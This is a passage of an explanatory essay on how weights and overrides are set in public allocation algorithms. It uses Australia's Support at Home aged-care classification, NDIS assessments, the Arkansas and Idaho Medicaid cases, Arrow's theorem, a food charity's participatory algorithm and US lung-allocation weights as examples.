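Choosing by neighbourhood does better in the first row because most people in the poorer neighbourhood need help and the assessments would use up a quarter of the budget. It does worse when the neighbourhoods are alike, or when there is enough money to help nearly everybody in need.

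*Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) proves a general version of this result. In its model, individual predictions do better than allocation by unit, such as a neighbourhood or school, only if inequality between the units is low and the budget is high. This holds even if the predictions the agency pays for are perfect. The paper illustrates the result with school districts, using household income as a proxy for welfare. It assumes that prediction takes a fifth of the budget and that local staff can exclude the best-off 30 per cent of pupils. Allocation by district did better in the Los Angeles area and New York, while individual prediction did better in Utah, where the districts were more alike.

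*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) adds privacy to the model. Receiving an anti-poverty payment can reveal that someone is poor, and the pattern of who gets help can reveal things about other people. Jacobsen and Kohli require that one person's data hardly affect what anyone else receives, which an agency can achieve by adding random noise to its calculations. In a neighbourhood of 1,000 people, one resident changes the proportion in need by only a tenth of a percentage point, so a small amount of noise is enough to hide her.

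They found that the level of privacy had little influence on which method was better. Units did better when budgets were small, data were expensive, average welfare was low, inequality was high and individual welfare was hard to predict. For large populations and the best possible prediction model, they derive a condition under which units win:

r × (1 − G) × h / σ ≤ 1/2

Here r is the share of people the budget can help, G measures inequality between units from 0 to 1, h is the share of people who are already doing well, and σ is the typical error that even the best model would make. If the council can help 30 per cent of people, G is 0.4, half the population is already doing well and σ is 0.4, the left side is about 0.23, so the council should choose by neighbourhood. The condition comes from comparing limits on how much each method could lose, so it is a guide rather than a forecast for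 a particular town.

Both papers add up everyone's welfare, so they give no special weight to someone like Joan, who is badly off in a comfortable neighbourhood. An agency that wants to prioritise such people has a reason to assess individuals even if doing so lowers total welfare. The case for assessment also depends on the kind of help. The council can open a lunch club or send befrienders to a neighbourhood without scoring anybody. But it can't help Arthur to dress without first finding out what he needs, so skipping his assessment would save little.

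### Overrides

When the council does score individuals, it can let a human decision-maker override the algorithm's result in a particular case. This power is at the centre of a dispute in Australian aged care. In Joan's case, the assessor could honestly record her need for help with washing and dressing as 6, which leaves her index at 40, then add what the form leaves out, that pain keeps her awake, and recommend the six hours anyway.

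No questionnaire can anticipate every circumstance, and forbidding overrides won't stop professionals from using their judgement. Manheim describes how an American insurer may pay to treat panic disorder but not generalised anxiety disorder. A clinician whose patient can't otherwise afford care may be tempted to change the diagnosis. Similarly, an assessor who can't override the questionnaire can change Joan's washing score.

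When assessors override the index and write down why, the council also learns where the index fails. If 45 of 100 overrides mention pain, the next questionnaire should probably ask about it. But overrides are a biased sample of the index's errors, because assessors will notice problems most often in people who explain themselves well, and may not bother with an override when the paperwork takes an hour. The council should therefore ask a second assessor to review some randomly chosen cases without an override.

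The same discretion can make decisions inconsistent. Suppose two assessors each see 100 similar people with an index just above the limit. One overrides the result for 5 of them and the other for 25, so 20 people get help only because of who visited them. An assessor may also favour a friend's mother or a family that threatens to complain. Manheim warns that managers who can choose when to apply a measure may use it to disguise decisions they made for other reasons. When the hours are fixed, every override in someone's favour takes help from somebody else, who will probably never know.

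The council can limit these risks by requiring a second person who hasn't met the claimant to approve each override, and by comparing how often different assessors use overrides and for whom. It could also set aside some hours for overrides. If the approved requests need more hours than that, a lottery among them would be fair and would test the assessors' judgement. If the people who lose the draw do worse over the next year than others with the same index, the assessors will have seen something that the index misses.

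## Who sets the weights in systems now in use

In Australia's Support at Home programme, an algorithm sets each older person's level of funding, and the assessor cannot overrule it even if she thinks the result is clinically wrong. The federal government started the programme on 1 November 2025 to pay for nursing, washing, cleaning and similar help so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. By 30 June 2026 more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages, and over 106,000 were still waiting for their approved level of help, according to *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, Head Topics' digest of a story by the public broadcaster ABC.

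### From an interview to a funding level

Applicants first wait for an interview. About 113,150 people were waiting in October 2025, and the average wait was 53.5 days, according to *Aged care single assessment system* by the national auditor, ANAO. At the interview, an assessor from an organisation contracted by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing records the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. The department's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User Guide* sets out questions on the reason for the assessment, the person's existing support, and their health and function. The questionnaire includes 11 clinically validated tests, some of which the assessor uses only if earlier answers call for them.

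A classification algorithm then combines the answers. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a collection of its internal papers, describes three layers:

1. what the person is able to do;
2. how well the help they already have meets their needs;
3. "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and similar help.

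The algorithm assigns the person to one of eight levels of ongoing funding, to a separate home support programme, or to neither. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* reports that the department insists this is a set of rules and not artificial intelligence. That is probably correct, but the distinction doesn't help someone find out why she was assigned level 4.

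Aged Care Decisions, a commercial advice site, summarises the rules near the top of the scale in plain words:

| Help needed | Help missing | Other factors adding to need | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | Much | Yes | 8 |
| A lot | Much | No | 7 |
| A lot | Some | Yes | 7 |

If the summary is right, the rules implicitly weight the dimensions, even though they list no numerical weights. Someone who needs a lot of help and has other factors adding to her needs drops one level if she goes from missing "much" of that help to missing "some" of it. She also drops one level if the other factors no longer apply but she is still missing much of the help.

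Measuring need by the help a person lacks is also a value judgement. Arthur's daughter and her family may already do most of what he needs, so the algorithm could record that he lacks little. Joan can do more for herself but has nobody to do the rest, so her recorded need could be greater. Directing public money to people without relatives is defensible, but the more unpaid care Arthur's daughter gives, the less public help he may get.

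A separate algorithm assigns each person a priority category (urgent, high, medium or standard), which affects how soon the funding arrives. These categories work like the ranked tiers that some agencies use instead of person weights.

### What one level is worth

The table shows the annual budgets, in Australian dollars, from the department's *Classifications for ongoing services* as of 1 July 2026.

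| Level | Annual budget | Step up from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,010 | |
| 2 | $16,451 | $5,441 |
| 3 | $22,537 | $6,085 |
| 4 | $30,469 | $7,932 |
| 5 | $40,730 | $10,261 |
| 6 | $49,365 | $8,636 |
| 7 | $59,660 | $10,295 |
| 8 | $80,137 | $20,477 |

Subsidy rates rose again on 1 October to cover higher nurses' wages, according to the department's *Funding for Support at Home*, so current budgets are somewhat larger. A tenth of each budget goes on care management. If an hour of help costs $100, someone placed at level 4 who belongs at level 5 loses about 92 hours a year, or just under two hours a week. Someone placed at level 7 who belongs at level 8 loses about three and a half hours a week. Which of those two levels a person gets may depend on whether an assessor's answers amount to "some" missing help or "much".

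Some people at first receive only part of the budget for their approved level. The government decides how many places are available at each level and how many are "interim", as an explanatory statement on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025) sets out. An interim place carries 60 per cent of the approved budget, while people in the urgent category get all of it, according to the department's *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025). Someone approved for level 5 who receives interim funding therefore has about $24,400 a year, less than the full budget at level 4.

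### Who wrote the rules and who closed the override

In February 2021 a royal commission recommended a single programme and a single assessment process to replace the existing ones. The department developed the questionnaire and in April 2023 began a three-month trial, which collected 22,002 assessments. It then had to decide how much support to give for a given set of answers.

The best way to set the weights in Australia's aged care algorithm would have been to record what care people with different needs received and whether it worked. *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* (Hindustan Times, April 2026) finds no public evidence that anyone did this. Experts instead scored how much support a person with particular answers would need, so the dimension weights seem to come largely from expert judgement. According to the same analysis, the errors of the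 11 tests compound when the tool combines them. The errors could also partly cancel out, and only comparing the tool's results with what later happens to people would show which effect is larger.

Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reviewed the trial data for the department. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants had taken the tests for incontinence or depression, probably because few met the criteria for them. Assessors used the memory tests very little until the department reminded them halfway through the trial. The firm thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. It understood that substantial testing would inform how far a human decision-maker kept the final say, and it treated whether to remove that person as outside its remit.

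The Busselton-Dunsborough Times' *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* traces the ban on overrides to a decision by Anthony Albanese's government in the 2024–25 budget. Officials also told a Senate hearing that they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm. David Pocock, an independent senator, objected that no independent clinicians had verified its results.

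The guidance to assessors took longer to change. In May 2025 it still let them accept or adjust the result, according to the aged care news site HelloCare (2025). The revised manual, released on 31 October, the day before the programme began, limited overrides to residential care and short-term programmes such as end-of-life care. Officials explained that, for ongoing help at home, section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets the criteria for each level and doesn't allow any other level. The override button is still on the screen, but the department monitors who uses it. In its prepared answers for assessors, the department also rules out overrides for First Nations people and advises using culturally appropriate tests instead.

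An applicant has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to review her level. The reviewer could correct a wrong answer but, if bound by the same Rules, probably couldn't award a level that the correct answers don't produce.

The Rules also left out part of the formula. In October 2025 an official wrote in an internal email that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box, but acknowledged that the Rules spelled out only the first two layers. The third layer consists of regression equations that give each compounding factor a numerical weight, so an applicant could know that compounding factors mattered but not how much.

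### How a budget limit gets into a measure of need

A government with limited money can restrict help in several ways, some of which change what counts as need. Suppose 1,000 people have need scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. People who score below 50 count as low need and get $10,000 a year, those who score from 50 to 80 count as medium need and get $20,000, and those who score higher count as high need and get $40,000. This costs $19 million a year, but the government has only $17 million.

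It could reduce every budget by about a tenth, or keep the budgets and make some people wait. It could also raise the boundary for high need from 80 to 90. The cost then falls to exactly $17 million, nobody has to wait, and the records show 100 fewer people with high needs, though those 100 people are no better off. A waiting list is hard on the people on it, but it leaves a public record of the shortage, and moving the boundary removes that record.

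Australia openly limits the number of places and pays interim budgets. It is unclear whether money also influenced the boundaries between its levels. Taylor Fry noted that the trial data would be used both to develop the classification and to estimate the programme's cost, but this is ordinary planning and doesn't show that anyone moved a boundary to save money. The April analysis suggests that the algorithm may systematically assign less funding than experts would, and members of the Senate committee that investigated the programme argue that it often underestimates need. Even if a shortfall were proven, it could be the result of a mistake rather than an attempt to save money.

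There are also constraints other than money. Head Topics reports that the government underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year. Aged care minister Sam Rae blamed providers' limited capacity, but Ageing Australia, which represents providers, estimated that they could have served another 30,000 people. If the providers are right, some people were waiting even though there was money and staff to serve them.

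### The Ombudsman's findings

Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees the conduct of federal agencies, published his findings on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports his central conclusion that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The law did not allow assessors to replace a result they judged clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how the tool turned answers into results. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box", the description that the official had rejected a year earlier.

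The department defended the algorithm by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to revise the formula. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The 2024–25 budget came out in May 2024, so the government had probably decided against overrides before most of those assessments took place.

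The department argues mainly that a common rule is fair because, with limited funding, it gives people with similar needs the same amount wherever they live and whoever assesses them. This is a serious argument, but a common rule that leaves out something important leaves it out for everyone. The results are also only as consistent as the answers assessors enter. The department relies on assessors' clinical judgement for those answers, yet the Ombudsman found it had not checked whether all of them held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*.

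Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports the Ombudsman's view that many of the algorithm's outcomes were inappropriate and that "a reasonable person would, in my view, lack confidence" in the system's fairness. He did not test whether the results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong, so his evidence supports the concern about fairness better than it supports any estimate of an error rate. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a ten-to-eleven-month wait despite substantial needs. As SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* points out, a case like this illustrates the possible consequences but isn't a statistical evaluation.

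The number of appeals doesn't give the missing figure either. About 800 people had asked for a review by April 2026, and Liao, writing for an aged care guide, describes a nearly sixfold rise in requests. Some of those people may have been given the right level, and people given the wrong one may never have appealed because nobody told them how the algorithm reached it.

On 6 October, shortly before the Ombudsman's findings appeared, the department published information about the classification algorithm. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. If so, they can work out how much each answer counts, for instance by changing one answer at a time and noting when the level changes. They would still need evidence about people's lives to judge whether those weights are sensible.

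### What the government and the Senate have proposed

Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important would change the law so that the officials who make the decisions could replace a result with their own decision when it was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. In July the government had announced that assessors would be able to refer results they thought wrong to the department, but Anderson doubted this was enough. On 16 October the government announced a stronger review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. Ageing Australia welcomed planned legislation to allow human intervention when a level or priority category is "clearly incorrect".

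The choice between these proposals could affect many claimants. The Ombudsman would let the decision-maker correct an ordinary mistake before the letter goes out. A route for exceptional cases sends the problem to someone else, and a claimant whose level is wrong by one step may not qualify, even though that step is worth at least $5,400 a year.

Other public bodies had already criticised the programme. In April the Australian Human Rights Commission called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). In July the Inspector-General of Aged Care argued in *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* (2026) that the programme's settings, including flaws in the tool, long waits and co-payments, were too often hastening older people's decline.

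According to the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program*, the committee had been due to report on 24 November 2026. It instead issued an interim report with 19 recommendations and extended its inquiry to November 2027. It called for the law to be changed immediately so that clinicians could override the algorithms at the point of assessment. It also wanted the department to review co-payments, under which recipients pay 5 to 80 per cent of the cost of services such as cleaning and gardening. The chair, Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens, accused the system of rationing care. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, said the committee had confirmed the opposition's position. Senators from the governing Labor party reserved comment until the final report.

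The government has also announced an independent review of the classification and the priority mechanisms, and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027. Unlike the Ombudsman, that review could compare the algorithm's results with what independent clinicians would have decided.

### What Robodebt has to do with it

Ruston said the government had ignored the lessons of Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients in the second half of the 2010s. The scheme compared the income people had declared with an average calculated from their annual income. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits. Her income averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year, so she seems to have hidden earnings while on benefits.

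Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* argues that the comparison with Robodebt only partly fits, because an aged care assessor still interviews the person, whereas Robodebt sent out notices without anyone looking at the case. Robodebt's averaging also had no proper basis in law, while the Aged Care Rules require the algorithm's result, so the aged care system is easier to defend in court and harder for an official to correct.

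The royal commission into Robodebt, which reported in 2023, recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a way to seek review, a plain-language explanation, and public access to the rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The Ombudsman found that the department had complied with neither recommendation.

### Planned assessments for disability support

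The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for disabled Australians, and an earlier government tried to standardise participants' budgets. In a trial of "independent assessments", health professionals used a tool that assigned each person to one of 400 "personas" and based a budget on the result. iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"* reports that disabled people's groups thought 400 types could not capture the variety of their needs, and that the government abandoned the plan in July 2021.

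The scheme still used algorithms, but in a weaker role. iTnews reported in 2023 that a computer produced a "typical support package" from a person's age, disability and level of function, using the average requirements of similar people. Staff could modify the package, and an official had to approve the plan. Bill Shorten, then the responsible minister, promised to keep human approval.

A 2024 amendment to the law governing Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) provided for a new planning process, in which an assessor measures a person's support needs and the agency that runs the scheme calculates the person's budget using a method the government sets out in a legal instrument. In September 2025 the agency announced that it would use a structured interview called I-CAN for these assessments. In August 2026 the Senate debated a further bill that largely kept to the cuts in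 the government's budget that year. The government forecast savings of $37.8 billion over four years, according to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026).

Critics predict the cuts will do harm and doubt the states will have alternative services ready in time. Healthed sees the NDIS following aged care towards a system in which scores replace descriptions and outsiders can't inspect the weights. This may be right, but the forecast savings aren't evidence that the new assessments will understate need, because a government can also save money by moving people to other services or restricting what the scheme pays for. A better test would compare budgets before and after the change for people whose circumstances have stayed the same.

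### Arkansas: a formula without proper notice

American courts have already dealt with formulas of this kind. In Arkansas, nurses used to recommend how many hours of home care a disabled or elderly person should get from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced that judgement with an algorithm. A nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but software used some of the answers to sort people into about two dozen groups, and everyone in a group got the same number of hours.

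The groups came from the same international family of assessments as the Canadian priority algorithm. Researchers had designed them to distinguish people by how much care they typically use. A state that adopts such groups still has to decide how many hours of care each group gets, and its budget can influence that decision. If it cuts one group's hours from 40 a week to 32, everyone in the group loses a fifth of their care even though their assessments haven't changed. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32 under the new system.

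Bradley Ledgerwood and several others sued. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from using the algorithm on them. They argued successfully that the department had not given the public the required notice of the new rule, because its notice did not mention that an algorithm would replace the nurses' discretion. In 2018 a trial judge invalidated the rule on that ground.

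The lawsuit forced officials and the algorithm's designer to explain the algorithm under questioning, which exposed errors in how the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy. Neither ruling decided how many hours anybody needed or what the right weights were. From 2019 the state used a different assessment, with standard times for tasks such as bathing. A claimant can dispute a standard time more easily than being placed in a group, because she knows how long she takes to bathe.

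### Idaho: a formula built on past spending

Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare set annual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities by putting each person's assessment results into a formula based on past spending. The predicted cost became a limit on what the person could receive. When many budgets fell in 2011, the state refused to disclose the formula, saying it was a trade secret. A federal judge ordered the state to disclose it.

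A formula based on past spending brings old budget limits into new estimates of need. Suppose people with a certain set of answers needed $50,000 of support a year, but the state had always paid for only $40,000. A formula that predicted spending perfectly would give the next such person $40,000, and the state could call this an individual assessment of her needs. The American hospital software that used cost as a proxy for illness made the same kind of error.

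In the participants' case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal appeals court agreed in 2015 that the state's notices had not properly explained why budgets were falling. In 2016 the trial judge, B. Lynn Winmill, held that the formula was so unreliable that it violated the constitutional right to due process. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, which represented the participants, said the state had discarded about two thirds of its records because of errors and gaps before fitting the formula to the rest.

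The judge went further than the Arkansas courts by requiring the state to test its formula regularly, adopt written standards for appeals, and ensure that participants who needed help with a challenge had a suitable representative. The last requirement matters because people who can't understand the letter can make little use of a right of appeal. Under a settlement that the court approved in 2017, the state agreed to develop a new method with input from participants. The judge had not prescribed any weights, so the settlement left that choice to the development process.

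### Who decided what, and who could object

| | Support at Home | Planned NDIS budgets | Arkansas | Idaho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Federal department | Agency that runs the scheme | State department, using researchers' groups | State department |
| Dimension weights | Department, largely from experts' scores | Method that the government sets in a legal instrument | Researchers defined the groups, and each group had fixed hours | Statistical fit to past spending |
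| Priority order | Separate algorithm under the Rules | No ranking, since everyone eligible gets a budget | Not part of the formula | Not part of the formula |
| Total budget | Federal government | Federal and state governments | State and federal governments | State and federal governments |
| Means of objecting | Departmental review; complaint to the Ombudsman | Under the existing scheme, internal review and a tribunal | State courts | State appeals, then federal courts |

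The ways to object mostly suit people whose answers were recorded wrongly. If an Australian assessor recorded that Joan can dress herself when she can't, a reviewer can correct that. If the record is accurate but the formula gives too little weight to pain or loneliness, an ordinary review has nothing to correct. In Arkansas and Idaho, people who objected to the formula itself had to find a lawyer, and the judges who agreed with them ruled on notice, reliability and reasons. No one on the list had the job of hearing claimants who thought the weights were wrong.

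## Who should set the weights, and by what procedure

A court can strike down a formula, but someone else has to write its replacement. The council has at least seven candidates for deciding how much weight to give washing relative to company, and Joan relative to Arthur.

| | Know most about | Might gain from | Open to pressure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Other claims on public money | Weights that suit likely voters | Lobbyists |
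| Officials | How the service runs | Weights that keep spending down | Ministers and managers |
| Experts | What each need leads to | More weight on their own field | Whoever picks the panel |
| General public | What residents will pay for | Lower taxes | Campaigns and loaded questions |
| Affected people | What living with a need is like | Weights that suit their own condition | Providers and large charities |
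| The claimant | Her own life | More support for herself | Relatives and providers |
| The developer | How the algorithm behaves | Weights that please the buyer | The agency that pays |

Elected legislators have the best claim to choose the person weights, because deciding how much more Arthur's points should count than Joan's means deciding how to share public money, and voters can remove legislators who share it badly. But few legislators will ever debate whether washing should be weighted 0.5 or 0.4. They usually pass a law in general terms and leave the numbers to a department. Their vote gives those numbers little authority if they never saw the likely effects. They could instead vote on worked cases that show who would get help under each option.

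Officials see thousands of assessments and can correct a mistake in weeks, while amending a law may take a year. But they also have to stay within a budget, and they can do so by lowering the weight on a common need. An official who does this may sincerely believe the need was overrated, so there is good reason for someone else to check the change.

Experts can rule out weights that rest on a factual mistake. A geriatrician can estimate how much a fall or loneliness shortens life, but she can't tell from her training how many lonely evenings are as bad as one fall. The developer has similar knowledge, having seen how small changes to a weight affect thousands of cases. The developer often sets the weights by default, because the software can't be tested without them. But nobody who depends on the service chose the developer, and an agency that buys the weights along with the software may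 be unable to publish them.

Residents pay for the service and any of them may need it one day, so they have reason to consider both its cost and the needs of the people who use it. Most have never needed help to dress, though, and their prejudices may affect the weights they choose. Das recalls a Seattle committee that decided who would get dialysis in the 1960s. It relied heavily on judgements of social worth, which favoured people who were better off.

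People who use the service know what a missed visit is like. They also compete with each other for the same hours, but not on equal terms. People with Parkinson's disease may have a national charity to speak for them, while lonely people usually don't. The people who know most about what a formula leaves out may be those who were refused the service because of it, and they are hard to find.

The remaining option is for Joan to choose her own weights, so that nobody imposes their idea of a good life on her. But she has the most to gain from choosing weights that suit her, and how much of a problem this is depends on what the council uses them for.

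### Public reasoning or a fixed list

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, the two philosophers most closely associated with the capability approach, disagree about how much should be open to decision, whoever decides. Nussbaum defends a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, relationships with other people, play, and control over one's environment. She holds that a just government must bring everyone up to a minimum level of each, and that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortfall in another. Sen has refused to endorse such a list. In a 2004 essay, he objected to a single fixed list that theorists draw up for all purposes without public discussion, though not to lists in general. He argued that the right items and weights depend on the purpose, and that people revise their values when they have to defend them to others.

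Nussbaum's best argument is that discussion would fail some people. If the town's residents are mostly fit and sociable, they might leave company off the list, and Joan, who says she has got used to the quiet, might not object. A list that protects companionship would protect her even if she didn't object. In a 2003 essay Nussbaum complained that Sen's approach offers little guidance about justice unless he says which capabilities matter most.

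But a list that nobody has debated can also fail people by omitting whatever its author didn't notice, as the council's questionnaire omits pain. Nussbaum accepts part of this. She describes her list as open to revision and expects each country to work out its own details.

If she is right that no amount of company can make up for being left unwashed, a weighted average is the wrong formula for anyone below the minimum, and the council needs floors first. When it can't bring everyone up to the minimum, someone has suffered an injustice by her account, but her list doesn't settle whom to help first. A council with six hours to give and two people below the minimum still needs weights, and it is hard to avoid Sen's demand that those weights be argued over in public.

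### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Suppose that residents debate the weights and still disagree. Arrow's theorem limits the ways of combining their views. It concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

1. if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group;
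2. the group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two;
3. no one person's ranking always prevails.

Three residents are enough to show the difficulty. They are choosing between weights that favour care, health or company.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | Care | Health | Company |
| Resident 2 | Health | Company | Care |
| Resident 3 | Company | Care | Health |

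Two of the three voters prefer care to health, two prefer health to company, and two prefer company to care. Each option loses to one of the others in a majority vote, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner.

Arrow proved that no rule works for every possible pattern of rankings, but the patterns that cause trouble may not occur. His theorem therefore does not show that democratic choice is arbitrary, though people sometimes read it that way. If residents disagree only about the weight on company, and each prefers weights closer to their own favourite, no alternative can beat the median favourite in a majority vote.

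The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone. Numerical weights give the council more information than rankings, and it could average them, but averaging rewards exaggeration. If three residents want company to have a weight of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the average is 0.4. The third resident can raise it to her preferred 0.5 by claiming to want 0.8. The median would stay at 0.4 however much she exaggerated. But when there are several weights to set, the medians may not add up to 1. If each of three residents gives 0.6 to a different dimension and 0.2 to the other two, the median for every dimension is 0.2, and the weights add up to only 0.6. The council would have to scale them up, which can give people a reason to exaggerate again.

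So the council can combine people's views if it chooses which imperfection to accept. The theorem doesn't cover whose views to include or who should write the options.

### A food charity's algorithm

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose the recipient of each donation by hand, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how the people involved spent a year designing an algorithm to recommend recipients. The 23 participants were three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, counting a couple who took part together as one. Fifteen participants completed every stage.

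Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions. Each question described two recipients, with details such as the travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the weeks since the last donation, and the participant chose which should get the food. A computer then estimated the weights that best predicted that person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and many answered more questions afterwards. Finally, they saw how the trained model and their own rule handled 50 new pairs of recipients, and picked the one that represented them better. Ten chose the trained model and five chose their own rule.

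For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives each option one point for every option ranked below it. In Lee and colleagues' illustration, one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Option b wins with three points, and a has two. But if c drops out, a and b tie with one point each. The Borda count therefore violates the second of Arrow's conditions, and whether one pantry beats another can depend on whether a third is open.

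Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Each staff member therefore had about 15 votes in 100, and each recipient organisation had three.

The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
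| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without making journeys longer. These results come from old records, which can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips. The charity had not yet put the algorithm into use, and the design leaves the final choice to a dispatcher, who sees the top twelve recommendations and how each group ranked them.

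People learned from taking part. One member of staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but found that many didn't. The method also affected the answers. Another member of staff favoured poor areas when she wrote a general rule but short journeys when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. Views can also shift over time, so a model of a person's judgement may soon be out of date. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), someone who worked on an allocation system reports that many participants finished with priorities very different from those they started with.

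The people who eat the food took no part. Pantry staff represented them, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how the deliveries worked. If the council followed this example, care providers would represent Joan.

Lee and colleagues think it almost impossible for a participant to gain by misstating their views, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. This argument is convincing for a donor but less so for a pantry, whose size and neighbourhood stay the same from one donation to the next. A large pantry could slightly improve its chances every time by giving weight to size. With three votes in 100 it wouldn't gain much, and the researchers agree that the question needs testing in practice.

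### Weighting the queue for lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States, used to sort lung patients into ranked classes, partly by whether they were within 250 nautical miles of the donor. A patient at 249 miles could therefore rank ahead of a much sicker one at 251. The network wanted to replace the classes with a single score out of 100, and asked for help with the weights, which would affect which patients survive.

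In 2020 it invited the public to weight the criteria online. According to Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, 196 people took part, of whom 44 per cent were transplant hospital staff and 31 per cent were patients or their families. Participants compared six criteria two at a time, making 15 pairs, and rated how much more important one was than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely). The average participant took eight minutes. Software then converted the ratings into weights.

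The table compares the public's weights with the weights the network's lung committee gave in its own version of the exercise and with the final weights. The committee's weights come from an early update from OPTN (2021), and the final weights come from *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021). The public column counts six groups of participants equally and does not add up to 100 because of rounding.

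| Criterion | Public | Committee | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 18 | 29 | 25 |
| Survival after the transplant | 19 | 13 | 25 |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| Being under 18 | 22 | 31 | 20 |
| Having once donated an organ | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Short distance and easy transport | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The exercise was advisory. The committee used the answers to choose which sets of weights to simulate, then made its own decision. Still, on every criterion except biology, the final weights differ from the committee's own in the direction of the public's. The old score counted urgency twice as heavily as survival after a transplant, while participants wanted the two to count about equally. Simulations also predicted the best overall survival when each had a weight of 25 per cent. At a meeting in October 2021, a committee member defended the change by citing both the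 data and the public's answers, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2021). Because the two kinds of evidence agreed, it is hard to tell how much the public's view influenced the decision by itself.

The clearest test of the public's power was the weight for people who had once donated an organ. Participants wanted about 12 per cent, and the committee allowed 5. According to Miller and Alcorn, the committee chose the lower weight because such patients very rarely need a lung, a higher weight would have taken points from other criteria, and the urgency score would already reflect any harm from the donation. These are good reasons, and the committee published them, but its decision confirms that the public could not insist on its preferred weight.

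Simulations could also reveal effects of a weight that comparing pairs could not. Patients with blood types O and B find it harder to get a matching lung, so the score gives them extra points. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that weighting blood type above 10 per cent risked overcompensating and leaving patients with types A and AB worse off. The committee settled on 5 per cent for blood type and gave the rest of the biology weight to height and immune sensitivity.

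The average also depends on who takes part. Staff of the organisations that recover organs ranked past donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Alcorn reminds the committee that the exercise was not a public opinion survey. A similar exercise for kidneys had 431 participants. Larkin (2022) reports in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* that 65 per cent of them worked in transplant hospitals and only 10 per cent were patients.

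A public exercise also doesn't settle what happens afterwards. The American Society of Transplantation (AST, 2021) complained that it wasn't clear how the network would change the weights later or whether the public would have a say. Work on the kidney score began in summer 2020, but in May 2026 HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, still listed the policy proposal as a future step.

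### When the options are the problem

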